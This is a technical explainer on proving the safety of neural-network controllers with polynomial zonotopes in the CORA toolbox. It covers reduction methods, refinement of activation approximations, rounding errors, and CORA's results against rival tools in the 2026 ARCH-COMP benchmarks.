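The user chooses the threshold μ. The same μ allows a relatively wider independent part in higher dimensions, because a volume is a product over all coordinates. If the independent part is half as wide as the dependent part in every coordinate, the ratio is 1/4 in two dimensions and 1/32,768 in 15. With μ = 0.01, restructuring starts when the independent part reaches 10% of the dependent part's width in two dimensions, but only at 74% in 15. A user who moves from a small plant to a large one therefore has to lower μ sharply to restructure at the same relative width. The ratio can also stay at zero while the independent part grows. After the first reduction of the example set, the independent part is (3, 0), whose box has no height, so the ratio is zero however long that generator becomes.

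Each restructuring adds n factors, which later quadratic maps combine with all the others, so Kochdumper and Althoff cap the number of dependent factors. If the new factors would exceed the cap, the program encloses some of the old dependent generators in a zonotope to remove their factors. CORA still offers restructuring, which has its own section in the 2026 manual by Althoff and colleagues.

### A generator budget for each layer

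Inside a network, the number of generators depends on the degree of the polynomials that replace the activation functions. Ladner and Althoff set a budget for the output of a layer and reduce the set before the layer, so that the output will fit. If the budget is H generators and the highest degree in the layer is d, the set may enter with

H^(1/d)

generators. The rule follows from their count of the terms. Evaluating a polynomial of degree d on a set with h generators produces roughly hᵈ terms before merging.

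The reduction returns independent generators, but their polynomial step accepts only dependent ones. The program must therefore assign new dependent factors to the sides of the box, as in restructuring.

In their comparison on random sigmoid networks, Ladner and Althoff allowed up to a million generators and used 50 neurons per hidden layer and degrees up to 5. The table shows what the rule allows with these settings. Its last two columns leave out the 50 new error terms, and the merged counts are upper limits.

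| Degree | Generators on entry | Order on entry | Output before merging | Output after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,003,000 | 501,500 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 1,040,600 | 176,850 |
| 4 | 31 | 0.62 | 1,082,396 | 52,359 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.30 | 1,118,475 | 15,503 |

For degrees 4 and 5, the rule's generator budget is impossible to meet. A set that extends in all 50 directions needs at least 50 generators, and the set between two hidden layers normally extends in all of them because every neuron has its own error term. The program can exceed the budget, lower the degree or stop, but the paper does not specify which it does.

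Exceeding the budget would be manageable at degree 4. If the program boxed the whole set and entered the layer with 50 generators, it would have at most 316,250 after merging, compared with up to 3,478,760 at degree 5. In both cases, boxing would remove every link between the layer's output and the network's input, which in a control loop are the control input and the state.

The difficulty arises partly because the rule counts terms before merging them. At degree 5, it allows for a million generators, but at most 15,503 remain after merging. A rule based on the merged count would allow 67 generators at degree 4, which is enough for 50 neurons, but only 38 at degree 5, which is still too few. The program would also have to form more products before merging them.

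High degrees take much less computation at the beginning of the network. The random networks have two inputs, so the set enters the first activation layer with two generators. A polynomial of degree 5 turns these into at most 20, and the errors bring the total to 70. The second activation layer can then use degree 2 or 3 without reduction. With degree 2, it outputs up to 2,605 generators, which the third layer has to reduce to 1,000 to use degree 2 or to 100 to use degree 3.

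Raising the degree late in a network can therefore make the output set larger. The higher-degree polynomial reduces that layer's approximation error, but the order reduction before the layer may add more error than the polynomial removes. Ladner and Althoff saw this in an experiment where the program kept raising degrees for 15 rounds or until order reduction made the set explode. The program lasted more rounds before an explosion when it chose layers by approximation error multiplied by sensitivity, which measures how strongly a neuron affects the output. Choosing by approximation error alone concentrated the high degrees in the early layers, while the weighted rule spread them more evenly.

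### Other ways to shrink the zonotope

Step 4 of the reduction can use any method that encloses an ordinary zonotope in one with n generators, not just an upright box. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) divides the common methods into two groups. Boxing methods put a box around the surplus generators. The box can be parallel to the axes, as in the methods named after Girard and Combastel, or aligned with the main directions of the generators, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds. Absorption methods, such as Scott's, choose n of the existing generators as a basis, write the surplus ones as combinations of them, and lengthen the basis generators accordingly.

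The difference is large for long, thin sets. Take the generators (2, 2), (1, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.2), which have to be reduced to two. Since (1, 0.8) equals 0.45 times (2, 2) plus 0.5 times (0.2, −0.2), absorption lengthens the first generator by 45% and the last by 50%, which gives (2.9, 2.9) and (0.3, −0.3). The areas are:

| Set | Area |
|---|---|
| Original zonotope with three generators | 6.2 |
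| Absorption | 7.0 |
| Box along the principal directions | 7.5 |
| Box along the axes | 38.4 |

In a polynomial zonotope, a program can safely absorb one generator into another only if both are independent or both are among those it has already selected for enclosure. Lengthening a dependent generator whose factor also occurs elsewhere can remove points from the set. For example, the set of points (a + 0.5b, a²), with a and b between −1 and 1, contains (1, 1). Absorbing the term in b into the generator of a gives (1.5a, a²), where the second coordinate is 1 only if the first is 1.5 or −1.5. The new set therefore omits (1, 1), and a proof based on it would be invalid.

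RAZeR is a newer method for ordinary zonotopes that either boxes or absorbs each surplus generator, choosing whichever will add less to the set's bounds after the next linear step of the computation. In the example, suppose the basis is (2, 2) and (0.2, −0.2) and the surplus generator is (1, 0.8). If the next step leaves the set unchanged, boxing adds 1.8 to the sum of the half-widths and absorption adds 2.0, so RAZeR boxes the generator. If the next step rotates the set by 45 degrees, boxing adds 2.5 and absorption adds 1.4, so RAZeR absorbs it.

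Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR in CORA on eleven nonlinear problems, with order limits between 3 and 20. The final sets were tighter than those of the established methods in almost all cases, and computation took about 10% longer on average. Some runs with an established method ended in a set explosion. RAZeR did worse on the ROBE and JET benchmarks, and its developers attribute this to poor predictions of the next step.

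These results are encouraging for step 4, but they don't carry over directly to polynomial zonotopes. The method accounts for only the next linear step, whereas most of the precision lost in reducing a polynomial zonotope often comes from the quadratic terms and from factors that the selected and remaining generators share. It also doesn't determine which dependent generators to keep.

Trapiello and colleagues face the same choice in their related representation, the polynotope. They also rank monomials by the length of their generators and bound the short ones with a few new variables, or they limit the degree of the polynomials instead. Polynotopes do not distinguish between dependent and independent factors, and every new variable gets an identifier, so it can be tracked through later products from the start. This makes a separate restructuring step unnecessary but produces more monomials.

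### Relaxing exponents before the reduction

The methods above change how the selected generators are handled after their links are cut. Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, try to preserve the links before this step. Their method merges generators whose monomials are nearly equal and adds an independent generator to cover the difference.

One example is a polynomial zonotope with centre (2, 2), a generator (1, 2) with the monomial a₁a₂⁴, and a generator (−1, 3) with the monomial a₁a₂². In the first coordinate, the two terms almost cancel, and the true range is [1.75, 2.25]. Enclosing the set in a zonotope widens this range to [0, 4].

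For a₂ between −1 and 1, the powers a₂⁴ and a₂² differ by at most 0.25. The method replaces a₂⁴ with a₂², so that both generators have the same monomial and add up to (0, 5). To cover the error, it adds an independent generator, (0.25, 0.5), which is 0.25 times the one it changed. A zonotope around the new set has an area of 5 instead of 20. The range of the first coordinate is exact again, while the range of the second widens slightly, from [−3, 7] to [−3.5, 7.5]. If the program then encloses the set in an upright box, the box has an area of 5.5 instead of 40.

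Relaxation is meant to make the next reduction less harmful. It does not reduce the number of generators, because each merger removes a dependent generator and adds an independent one. It works best on high powers, because they differ less from each other. For a between −1 and 1, the largest difference between a and a³ is 0.38, between a³ and a⁵ 0.19, and between a¹¹ and a¹³ 0.06.

A set with many generators can be merged in many ways. The program treats each dependent generator as a node in a graph and connects two nodes if their monomials differ in only one exponent. The two differing exponents must both be even or both be odd, unless the lower one is zero. For each node, the program keeps only the connection with the smallest error, and it then merges generators along these connections. It never lowers an exponent below a chosen threshold. The running time grows with the square of the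 number of dependent generators.

Anyone implementing the method should check the sign of the centre shift in the printed formula. When all exponents of the changed monomial are even, the formula halves the error generator and shifts the centre by the other half. Lowering an even exponent raises the monomial's value, so the shift must go in the opposite direction from the one printed. For the set a⁴ − a², whose true range is [−0.25, 0], the printed formula gives [0, 0.25], and reversing the sign gives the exact range.

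Ladner and Althoff applied relaxation to the output sets of networks. For one image of a handwritten digit, they enlarged the allowed disturbance until zonotopes could no longer prove the classification. Polynomial zonotopes without splitting also failed, after 0.16 s. Polynomial zonotopes proved the classification in 23.22 s with recursive splitting of the output set, and in 0.27 s with relaxation instead of splitting.

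A broader test used random networks, with 50 runs for each size. The program reduced the output set with and without relaxation, then enclosed it by the usual quick methods. Relaxation gave tighter results on average for every network size. For the largest sigmoid networks, which have ten outputs, the interval enclosure with relaxation had 0.0009 times the volume of the one without it, which corresponds to roughly halving the width in each dimension. When the comparison set was bounded by splitting instead, relaxation often gave looser results, particularly for small networks.

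None of these tests involved a plant. In a control loop, the program would have to relax and reduce the set repeatedly, and each relaxation adds independent generators that later quadratic maps must enclose. It is still an open question whether the tighter reductions outweigh the effect of these added generators over 50 cycles.

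## How is a proof run in CORA, and what can be changed when it fails?

A CORA user describes the closed loop, the starting set and the specification in a short MATLAB script, and sets options that trade accuracy against computing time. A run can prove the specification, confirm a violation or be inconclusive. After an inconclusive run, the user can change the options, refine the analysis of the network, split the starting set or retrain the controller.

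### Setting up a run

CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) page uses a unicycle as its closed-loop example. This is a simple model of a car with two position coordinates x₁ and x₂, an angle x₃ that sets the direction of travel, and a speed x₄. In the competition version described by Sasaki and colleagues, the car moves according to

dx₁/dt = x₄ cos x₃, dx₂/dt = x₄ sin x₃, dx₃/dt = u₂, dx₄/dt = u₁ + w,

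where the disturbance w lies between −0.0001 and 0.0001. The controller has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and acts every 0.2 s. The car starts near the point (9.5, −4.5) and has to reach a small box around the origin within 10 s, during which the network runs 50 times.

The user first imports the network. CORA reads ONNX, NNet, YML and Sherlock files and converts networks from MATLAB's Deep Learning Toolbox. In this problem the plant receives the network's outputs minus 20, so the user has to add a final linear layer that subtracts 20, or CORA would analyse a different controller.

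Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, in *Manual v2026*, document the commands for the rest. With the imported network stored as nn, the script looks like this:

```
f   = @(x,u) [x(4)*cos(x(3)); x(4)*sin(x(3)); u(2); u(1)+u(3)];
sys = neurNetContrSys(nonlinearSys(f), nn, 0.2);

params.tFinal = 10;
params.R0 = polyZonotope(interval([9.5;-4.5;2.1;1.5], ...
                                  [9.55;-4.45;2.11;1.51]));
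params.U  = zonotope(interval(-1e-4, 1e-4));

goal = interval([-0.6;-0.2;-0.06;-0.3], [0.6;0.2;0.06;0.3]);
spec = specification(goal, 'safeSet', interval(10,10));

[R,res] = reach(sys, params, options, spec);
```

The plant function has three inputs, and the third is w. CORA connects the network's outputs to the plant's first inputs, here the first two, and treats the rest as uncertain. If the user listed w first, the script would still run, but the network would control the wrong variable.

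The specification consists of a set and a type. The reachable set must never touch an unsafe set and must always stay inside a safe set. The last argument limits the specification to a time interval, so users can write a goal region as a safe set that applies only at the end. They can also supply a temporal logic formula or their own test function.

The script leaves out the options, which control the accuracy. These are the main ones for a nonlinear plant:

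| Option | What it sets |
|---|---|
| timeStep | Length of a time step in the plant analysis, which can differ from the control cycle |
| tensorOrder | Expansion of the plant's equations: 2 keeps the linear terms, 3 also the quadratic ones |
| taylorTerms | Number of terms in the series for the matrix exponential |
| zonotopeOrder | Largest order of a set in the plant analysis |
| errorOrder | Order to which CORA reduces a set before it bounds the plant's approximation error |
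| polyZono | When to restructure a polynomial zonotope |
| nn.poly_method | How to choose the polynomial for an activation function |
| nn.num_generators | Largest number of generators inside the network |

With a time step of 0.01 s, the unicycle problem takes 20 plant steps per control cycle and 1,000 in total.

### From simulation to a verdict

CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof and rechecks any apparent violation with a set computation. The user chooses the number of runs and the share that start at corners of the starting set. The double pendulum's known failure lies at one of 16 corners. Ten runs from randomly chosen corners have a 48% chance of including that corner, and 50 runs have a 96% chance. For a box with 64 corners, like the quadrotor's, 50 such runs have only about a 54% chance of including a particular corner.

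The recheck gives a much smaller set than the full problem because it starts from a single state. The input interval of each neuron is then very narrow, and so is the error band of the polynomial that replaces its activation function. In a safety proof the enclosure must avoid the unsafe set, but in the recheck it must lie entirely inside that set at some moment, because otherwise the true state could still be outside it.

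Checking a goal takes more care. If the specification only requires the car to reach the goal box within 10 s, a car that is outside the box at 10 s may still have satisfied it by passing through earlier. The car violates the specification only if it stays outside the box for the full 10 s.

When no simulated run fails, CORA computes the reachable set from the full starting set and checks the specification. The verdict is "verified" if the check succeeds and "unknown" if it fails, because CORA has then found neither a counterexample nor a proof.

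The reach command returns only 1 or 0, and 0 can mean either that the controller is unsafe or that the check was inconclusive. CORA's command for checking a network without a plant returns true if the network is safe, false with a counterexample if it is unsafe, and empty if the check is inconclusive. The reach command also stops as soon as a specification fails, so an unsuccessful run can finish much sooner than a successful one.

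### Checking a curved set against a specification

For polynomial zonotopes, CORA's intersection and containment tests are all approximate, but they err on the safe side. If the intersection test finds no overlap, there is none, but it may report an overlap that doesn't exist. Any set that passes the containment test is contained, though a contained set may fail it. Since the 2026 version, the containment test also returns a certificate that is true only if CORA has established whether the set is contained.

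Ladner and Althoff check specifications with interval bounds, and they point out that the choice of coordinates can decide the result. Suppose that the cruise controller's gap to the car ahead is 40 + 5a and its own speed is 20 + 3a, with the same factor a between −1 and 1. The gap must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the speed. Bounded separately, the gap can be as small as 35 and the speed as high as 23, which would require a gap of 42.2, so the check fails. The program can instead compute the quantity that matters,

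40 + 5a − 1.4(20 + 3a) = 12 + 0.8a,

which is never below 11.2. This is above 10, so the specification holds. Ladner and Althoff apply the same idea to image classifiers by subtracting the score of the correct label from all the others before bounding them. The subtraction is a linear map, so it is exact.

A nonlinear set can still fail the check after this step, because the quick bounds treat monomials as unrelated. The resulting error can be arbitrarily large compared with the set. For example, the polynomial 32a⁶ − 48a⁴ + 18a² − 1 stays between −1 and 1 for a in [−1, 1], but enclosing it in a zonotope gives the range [−49, 49].

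*On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (2023) proves that checking exactly whether a polynomial zonotope intersects an unsafe set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This is true even if the unsafe set is a half-space, such as all states below a certain altitude, and the polynomials contain only products of two factors. To see why this is plausible, take one factor for each node of a graph and add up the products aᵢaⱼ over all edges. The sum is smallest when each factor is 1 or −1 and as many edges as possible join factors of opposite sign. Finding the smallest sum therefore means dividing the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the NP-hard maximum cut problem.

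The usual algorithm encloses the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one and checks that. If the result is inconclusive, it halves the range of a factor, multiplies the polynomials out again and checks both pieces. For a graph with three nodes and three edges, the sum is

a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₁a₃.

Its smallest value is −1, because at least two of the three signs must match. The zonotope gives a lower bound of −3. Splitting the range of a₁ in half leaves this bound unchanged. Splitting a₂ as well raises it to −2.5, and splitting all three ranges, which makes eight pieces, raises it to −1.5. If states below −2 are unsafe, the check therefore needs eight pieces to prove the set safe, even though the set never goes below −1.

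The bound also depends on which factor the program splits. If it splits only a₁, the bound stays at −3 however many pieces it makes. Even with a₁ fixed at 1, the sum is a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃, and each of these three terms can reach −1 when bounded separately.

The 2023 paper also shows that a split can make the enclosure worse. For example, the zonotope enclosure of the set a² is the exact range [0, 1] because the exponent is even. On the upper half of the range, a = 0.5 + 0.5b, so a² = 0.25 + 0.5b + 0.25b². The new linear term in b removes the advantage of the even exponent, and the enclosure becomes [−0.25, 1]. Another split raises the lower bound to −0.0625. A program can avoid the loss by keeping the old bounds wherever they are tighter, since every piece is part of the original set. The paper gives conditions under which repeated splitting converges to the polynomial zonotope.

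Splitting factors during a check takes much less computation than splitting the starting set, because the program doesn't have to repeat the reachability analysis. But it only helps with excess from the last step. It can't remove errors that have built up over earlier cycles, because they are already part of the polynomial zonotope.

### Rounding errors

The guarantees above assume exact arithmetic, but MATLAB's standard number format keeps only about 16 significant digits. If a set has centre 1 and a single generator of length 10⁻¹⁶, its upper end is slightly above 1, but MATLAB computes it as exactly 1, so a test of whether the set stays at or below 1 would wrongly succeed.

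Software can rule out such errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. CORA's developers warned in the 2016 manual that the toolbox's interval arithmetic did not account for finite machine precision, and advised users who needed this to buy INTLAB, a separate package. In the current manual, Althoff and colleagues offer tolerances to counteract floating-point errors and note that results may vary numerically between MATLAB versions. A tolerance does not restore the guarantee, because raising it in a containment test makes CORA more likely to accept points near the boundary, including points slightly outside.

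It is therefore safest to read a "verified" result as a proof about the model up to rounding error. For most control problems this is a minor limitation. The quadrotor's goal region, for example, is 0.12 wide and a single rounding error is around 10⁻¹⁶, so the computation would have to magnify the error enormously for it to matter. The risk is greater if the enclosure barely clears the unsafe set. Users can reduce this risk by slightly enlarging the unsafe set before the check, but this doesn't prove safety without a bound on the total rounding error. JuliaReach uses Taylor polynomials with interval coefficients for the plant, which can absorb rounding errors if each interval is rounded outwards.

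### Changing the settings

Althoff and colleagues warn that poorly chosen settings can make the enclosure too large to be useful, even when better settings would give a reasonable result. CORA has an adaptive algorithm that chooses settings for linear and nonlinear systems, and its developers are still working on automatic tuning.

When a proof fails, a good first step is to plot the enclosure together with simulated runs. If some runs nearly touch the unsafe set, the specification leaves little room for over-approximation, and even a very tight enclosure might fail. If the runs stay well away from the unsafe set, the enclosure is more likely too loose.

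Halving the time step is an easy experiment that reduces the error from holding the plant's quadratic terms constant during a step. If the final set hardly changes, the main error has another source. Raising tensorOrder from 2 to 3 lets the plant analysis keep quadratic terms. Higher limits on the order and the number of generators preserve more of the link between state and control input but take more time and memory.

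The user can also turn on restructuring by setting a finite threshold for the size of the independent part. The threshold is infinite by default, so CORA does not otherwise restructure. Once restructuring is on, the default cap is 20 dependent factors per state variable, or 300 for the quadrotor's extended system of 15 variables.

### Automatic refinement of the network

Ladner and Althoff automate the choice of which neurons need a better polynomial, which none of these settings determines. Their program first replaces every activation function with a straight line, computes the network's output set and checks the specification. If the check fails, the program raises the degree of some polynomials and tries again. It returns "verified" if a check succeeds and "unknown" if none succeeds within a fixed number of rounds.

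To choose the neurons, the program gives each one a score:

score = approximation error × sensitivity.

The approximation error is half the width of the band around the neuron's polynomial. The sensitivity is the neuron's influence on the network's outputs. The program computes it from derivatives, as in training, at a random point in the input set. For example, a neuron with error 0.2 and sensitivity 0.1 scores 0.02, while one with error 0.05 and sensitivity 1 scores 0.05. The program refines the second neuron first, although its error is smaller.

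If sensitivity is measured at a single point, a ReLU neuron that is inactive at that point scores zero however large its error is, because its derivative there is zero. Sigmoid and tanh neurons do not have this problem, since their derivatives are never zero.

Ladner and Althoff compare two ways of using the scores. Neuron-wise refinement raises the degree of the highest-scoring neuron and of every other neuron in its layer that scores at least a chosen fraction of the highest score. Layer-wise refinement raises the degree of every neuron in the layer with the highest combined score. On a small network with two hidden layers of five neurons, the neuron-wise method took ten refinements and the layer-wise method six to reach similar output sets. One neuron kept its straight line throughout the neuron-wise run, so the layer-wise method did some unnecessary work. The layer-wise method still usually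 gave better results in the larger tests, and Ladner and Althoff found no benefit in refining single neurons.

The program also keeps the tightest bounds l and u on each neuron's input from all rounds so far. This is valid because every round's interval contains all true inputs. The first round is especially useful because all its polynomials are lines, so the quick bounds on each computed set are exact if the input set is a box.

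The computed set can extend beyond the interval [l, u], and outside that interval the polynomial may be far from the activation function. The result is still a valid enclosure because no true input lies outside the interval, but the extra points can make it larger. The bounds are valid only for one input set, so a program cannot reuse them in the next control cycle.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

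Ladner and Althoff extend the single-layer convergence result from an earlier section to whole networks. The computed output set approaches the exact one if the number of rounds and the generator budget grow without limit, the sampling error δ goes to zero, and the score is proportional to the approximation error.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some neuron's error never goes to zero. Its layer must then be refined only finitely often, because endless refinement would remove the error. Since there are finitely many layers, some other layer must be refined endlessly, and it must keep a larger error to be chosen each time. But endless refinement would remove that error too. If the score includes sensitivity, the argument also needs the sensitivity to stay above zero.

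In practice, the hardest condition to meet is the unlimited number of generators, because it rules out order reduction. The theorem also applies only to the output set, not to the check against the specification. If the program makes that check with quick interval bounds, it may return "unknown" even when the set is exact. The theorem covers a single pass through the network, so it does not cover errors in the plant or their growth over many cycles.

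### Tests of the refinement

The first test used the random sigmoid networks from the previous section, with 4 to 16 layers and ten networks of each size. Ladner and Althoff count linear and activation layers separately, so these networks had two to eight activation layers. The table shows how often each of two of the six scoring rules led to the smallest output set. A tie counts for every tied rule.

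| Layers | Error alone | Error × sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 1 | 9 |
| 14 | 1 | 9 |
| 16 | 0 | 10 |

Sensitivity did not help in the smallest networks, where even a random choice was among the best rules five times. In networks with six or more layers, the combined score was best in 52 of 60 cases. In deep networks, the method was up to a thousand times faster than refining every neuron in every round without reusing bounds, partly because that baseline has to split sets to get usable bounds on the neurons' inputs.

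The second test used images of handwritten digits and a sigmoid network with six hidden layers of 200 neurons. Ladner and Althoff took ten images that they could verify using straight lines when each pixel varied by up to 0.012. They increased this radius until verification with straight lines failed. Refinement then verified all ten images at the larger radius, in 48 s on average. For the six images whose radii they list, the increase ranged from 4% to 114%. The experiment stopped just beyond the point where straight lines failed, so these figures don't measure how much refinement extends the radius.

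The quadrotor test is the most relevant here because it includes a plant. The program chose the polynomial degrees once, using the starting set, and kept them for the whole flight.

| Method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA with straight lines | Unknown | 15 s |
| CORA after one refinement | Verified | 296 s |
| POLAR, a tool based on Taylor models | Verified | 1,533 s |

With linear approximations in all activation layers, the set grew too large for a proof after a few time steps. Raising the approximation in the first activation layer to degree 2 was enough to complete the proof. Ladner (2024) uses the same two runs in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Environments* to show that refinement can help in closed loops.

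The running times support a less precise conclusion, because POLAR's time is the published figure and the fivefold difference may partly reflect hardware. A complete run with straight lines might also take longer than 15 s, since the set exploded so early. Newer versions of the tools have different times, which are compared in the next section.

### Refinement or splitting

Splitting the starting set can give results that refinement can't. In the small ReLU network used earlier, with output max(0, x) − x for x between −1 and 1, a quadratic polynomial gives the quick bounds [−0.5, 1]. Splitting the input range at zero gives the exact range [0, 1], because ReLU is a straight line on each half. Splitting also reduces the approximation error in the plant, which higher polynomial degrees in the network affect only by keeping the sets smaller.

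The drawback of splitting is the number of pieces. Halving all six uncertain coordinates of the quadrotor gives 64 starting sets, and each has to go through 50 control cycles, so the program evaluates the network 3,200 times instead of 50. If each piece took 15 s, all 64 would take 16 minutes on one processor, compared with about five minutes for the refined run. Halving only four coordinates would give 16 pieces and take four minutes, slightly less than refinement, but 16 pieces may not be enough for a proof. If the pieces grow again during the flight and the program halves every piece once per cycle, there would be more than a billion pieces after 30 cycles.

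Ladner and Althoff designed their method to avoid this growth. CROWN-Reach, a rival tool, allows it and processes the pieces in parallel on GPUs and CPUs. CORA also splits the input set when it verifies a network without a plant, but each piece then passes through the network only once. The user can set how many pieces a split creates and how many input dimensions it cuts at once, and can have CORA choose the dimensions to which the output is most sensitive. Cutting every dimension would be infeasible for the digit images, which have 784 pixels.

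In a closed loop, substituting factor ranges as described earlier shows where splitting is needed with little computation. If the sets for half of a factor's range avoid the unsafe region, the program has to repeat the analysis only for the other half of the starting states. This works less well when order reduction has removed the original factors or when the independent part accounts for most of the set's size.

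### Changing the network

If the proof still fails, the user can retrain the controller so that its output sets are smaller. CORA supports this for both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. During training, it passes zonotopes through the network and minimises

(1 − τ) × ordinary loss + τ × size of the output set,

where τ lies between 0 and 1. A larger τ puts more weight on small output sets and less on the original task. The result is a new controller, so its performance has to be tested again and the proof has to start from the beginning.

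Ladner's talk also describes a way to simplify the proof. The program constructs a smaller network such that a proof for it implies one for the original. Only the verification uses the smaller network, and the drone or car keeps its original controller.

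## What can CORA prove on the standard closed-loop benchmarks, and how do its current rivals compare?

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition mentioned in earlier sections, ran its category for neural network controllers for the eighth year in 2026. The participants were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CORA gave a definite answer on 21 of its 23 instances, each a combination of plant, controller and specification. One of those answers covers only a small part of the prescribed starting set.

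All tools ran on the same server, so their times are easier to compare than times from separate papers. Sasaki and colleagues do not intend the results as a ranking, and they note that programming language also affects the times. Each team chose its own settings, and CORA's team tuned its settings for every benchmark.

### The twelve benchmarks

The table lists the benchmarks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses most of the same suite and gives several of the network sizes. The "Cycles" column shows how many times the network runs before the horizon.

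| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Control cycle | Cycles | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 0.1 s | 50 | Keep a safe distance |
| TORA, first controller | 4 | 3 of 100 | 1 s | 20 | Stay in a box |
| TORA, two other controllers | 4 | 3 of 20 | 0.5 s | 10 | Reach a box |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 0.2 s | 50 | Reach a box |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | 5 of 20, in nine networks | 1 s | 10 | Stay over 100 ft above or below another aircraft |
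| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 of 25 | 0.05 s | 20 | Keep the angle between 0 and 1 after 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 2 of 25 | 0.05 s or 0.02 s | 20 | Stay in a box |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | 0.1 s | 20 | Limit sideways position and angles |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | 0.1 s | 30 | Avoid a box |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 0.1 s | 50 | Settle at a given altitude |
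| Docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 1 s | 40 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance |
| Navigation, two controllers | 4 | 2 of 64 | 0.2 s | 30 | Avoid an obstacle and end in a goal region |
| CartPole | 4 | not stated | 0.02 s | 500 | Stay within 0.001 of the target from 8 s to 10 s |

TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight. In CartPole, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Attitude control turns a rigid body, such as a satellite.

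The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers that check a network without a plant can handle much larger ones.

### CORA's results in 2026

CORA verified 14 instances, falsified seven and left two unknown. It took less than 10 s on 19 of the 23. The table lists CORA's and CROWN-Reach's results for all benchmarks except VerticalCAS. The last column shows how many pieces CROWN-Reach split the starting set into, where its team reports a split.

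| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Verified, 3.2 s | Verified, 2.9 s | |
| TORA, stay in a box | Verified, 9.0 s | Verified, 2.9 s | 12 |
| TORA, reach a box (tanh) | Verified, 2.4 s | Verified, 5.9 s | |
| TORA, reach a box (sigmoid) | Verified, 4.7 s | Verified, 7.1 s | |
| Unicycle | Verified, 8.0 s | Verified, 10.5 s | |
| Single pendulum | Verified, 4.1 s | Verified, 0.6 s | |
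| Double pendulum, less robust | Unknown, 5.6 s | Verified, 67.3 s | 225 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | Falsified, 5.6 s | Falsified, 1.2 s | |
| Airplane | Falsified, 6.8 s | Falsified, 6.1 s | |
| Attitude control | Verified, 5.2 s | Verified, 3.2 s | |
| Quadrotor | Verified, 33.4 s | Verified, 3,465.8 s | 1,024 |
| Docking | Unknown, 95.0 s | No result listed | |
| Navigation, standard | Verified, 411.6 s | Verified, 134.9 s | 640 |
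| Navigation, robust | Verified, 2.3 s | Verified, 22.5 s | 25 |
| CartPole | Verified for a smaller starting set, 227.2 s | Unknown, 6.5 s | |

VerticalCAS accounts for the other eight instances, of which CORA verified three and falsified five, each in under 0.25 s. These results provide little evidence about polynomial zonotopes in a control loop, because CORA does not support multiple controllers in discrete time and its team wrote a separate algorithm for this benchmark. The original specification lets the pilot choose among several accelerations at each step. CORA's team fixed that choice to either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together, so the three proofs cover only some of the pilot's allowed choices. Without VerticalCAS, CORA's record is 11 verified, two falsified and two unknown.

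The two double pendulum controllers have confusing names, since the "more robust" one fails its specification and the "less robust" one passes its own. The more robust controller has to keep all four state variables below 1.5 for 0.4 s, and the less robust one has to keep them below 2 for 1 s.

### Docking: almost no room for error

No tool in the competition solved the docking benchmark for its full starting set. A spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below

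0.2 + 0.002054 · distance.

Its two position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and each velocity component starts between −0.28 and 0.28. CORA's team reports that simulated runs look stable but the reachable set explodes. In their general discussion, Sasaki and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the specification, which is the only nonlinear one in the suite.

The specification is also difficult to prove because it leaves a margin of less than 2% at the start. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the distance is 99 and the speed limit is 0.403, while the highest starting speed is 0.28 · √2, or 0.396. An enclosure that overestimates this speed by 2% already fails. JuliaReach proved the specification after its team halved the range of starting velocities, which raises the margin from 0.007 to 0.205.

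An older test also suggests that the formula is not the main obstacle. In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave CORA a docking problem with the same kind of speed limit, and CORA verified it over 120 cycles in 33.5 s. In that test, the positions started between 24 and 26 and the velocities had a single fixed value, which left a margin of about 0.075. But the network was also smaller, with 64 neurons per hidden layer instead of 256, so the starting set may not explain the whole difference.

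### The double pendulum and CartPole

The equations of the double pendulum multiply squared velocities by sines and divide by a term that depends on the angle between the two links. Quadratic approximations of such a plant have large errors unless the set is small, so CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 pieces. CORA can also split the starting set, but its team mentions no splitting for this problem, and a 5.6 s run leaves little time for it. The "unknown" result may therefore reflect how much time the team wanted to spend, and doesn't show that polynomial zonotopes can't handle the problem.

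CartPole is difficult because its network runs 500 times, ten times as often as the quadrotor's. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that such frequent control steps make the enclosures more conservative. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the controller removes 2% of the old error in each short cycle, while the analysis adds a new error e. The error then settles at

e / 0.02 = 50e.

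If the total must stay below 0.001, each cycle can add at most 0.00002. A controller that halves the error every cycle, as in the toy loop of the earlier sections, would allow 0.0005 per cycle.

CORA verified CartPole only after its team cut the starting set to 40% of its original radius in each of the four dimensions, which leaves 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the original volume. Covering the full starting set would take 81 boxes of that size, three per dimension. If each took as long as the verified one, checking them all would take about five hours on one processor. Verification might still fail, because the outer boxes start farther from the target.

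### What set-based training changes

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers for the same robot. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the network using individual states. The other comes from set-based training, which penalises large output sets, as described in the previous section.

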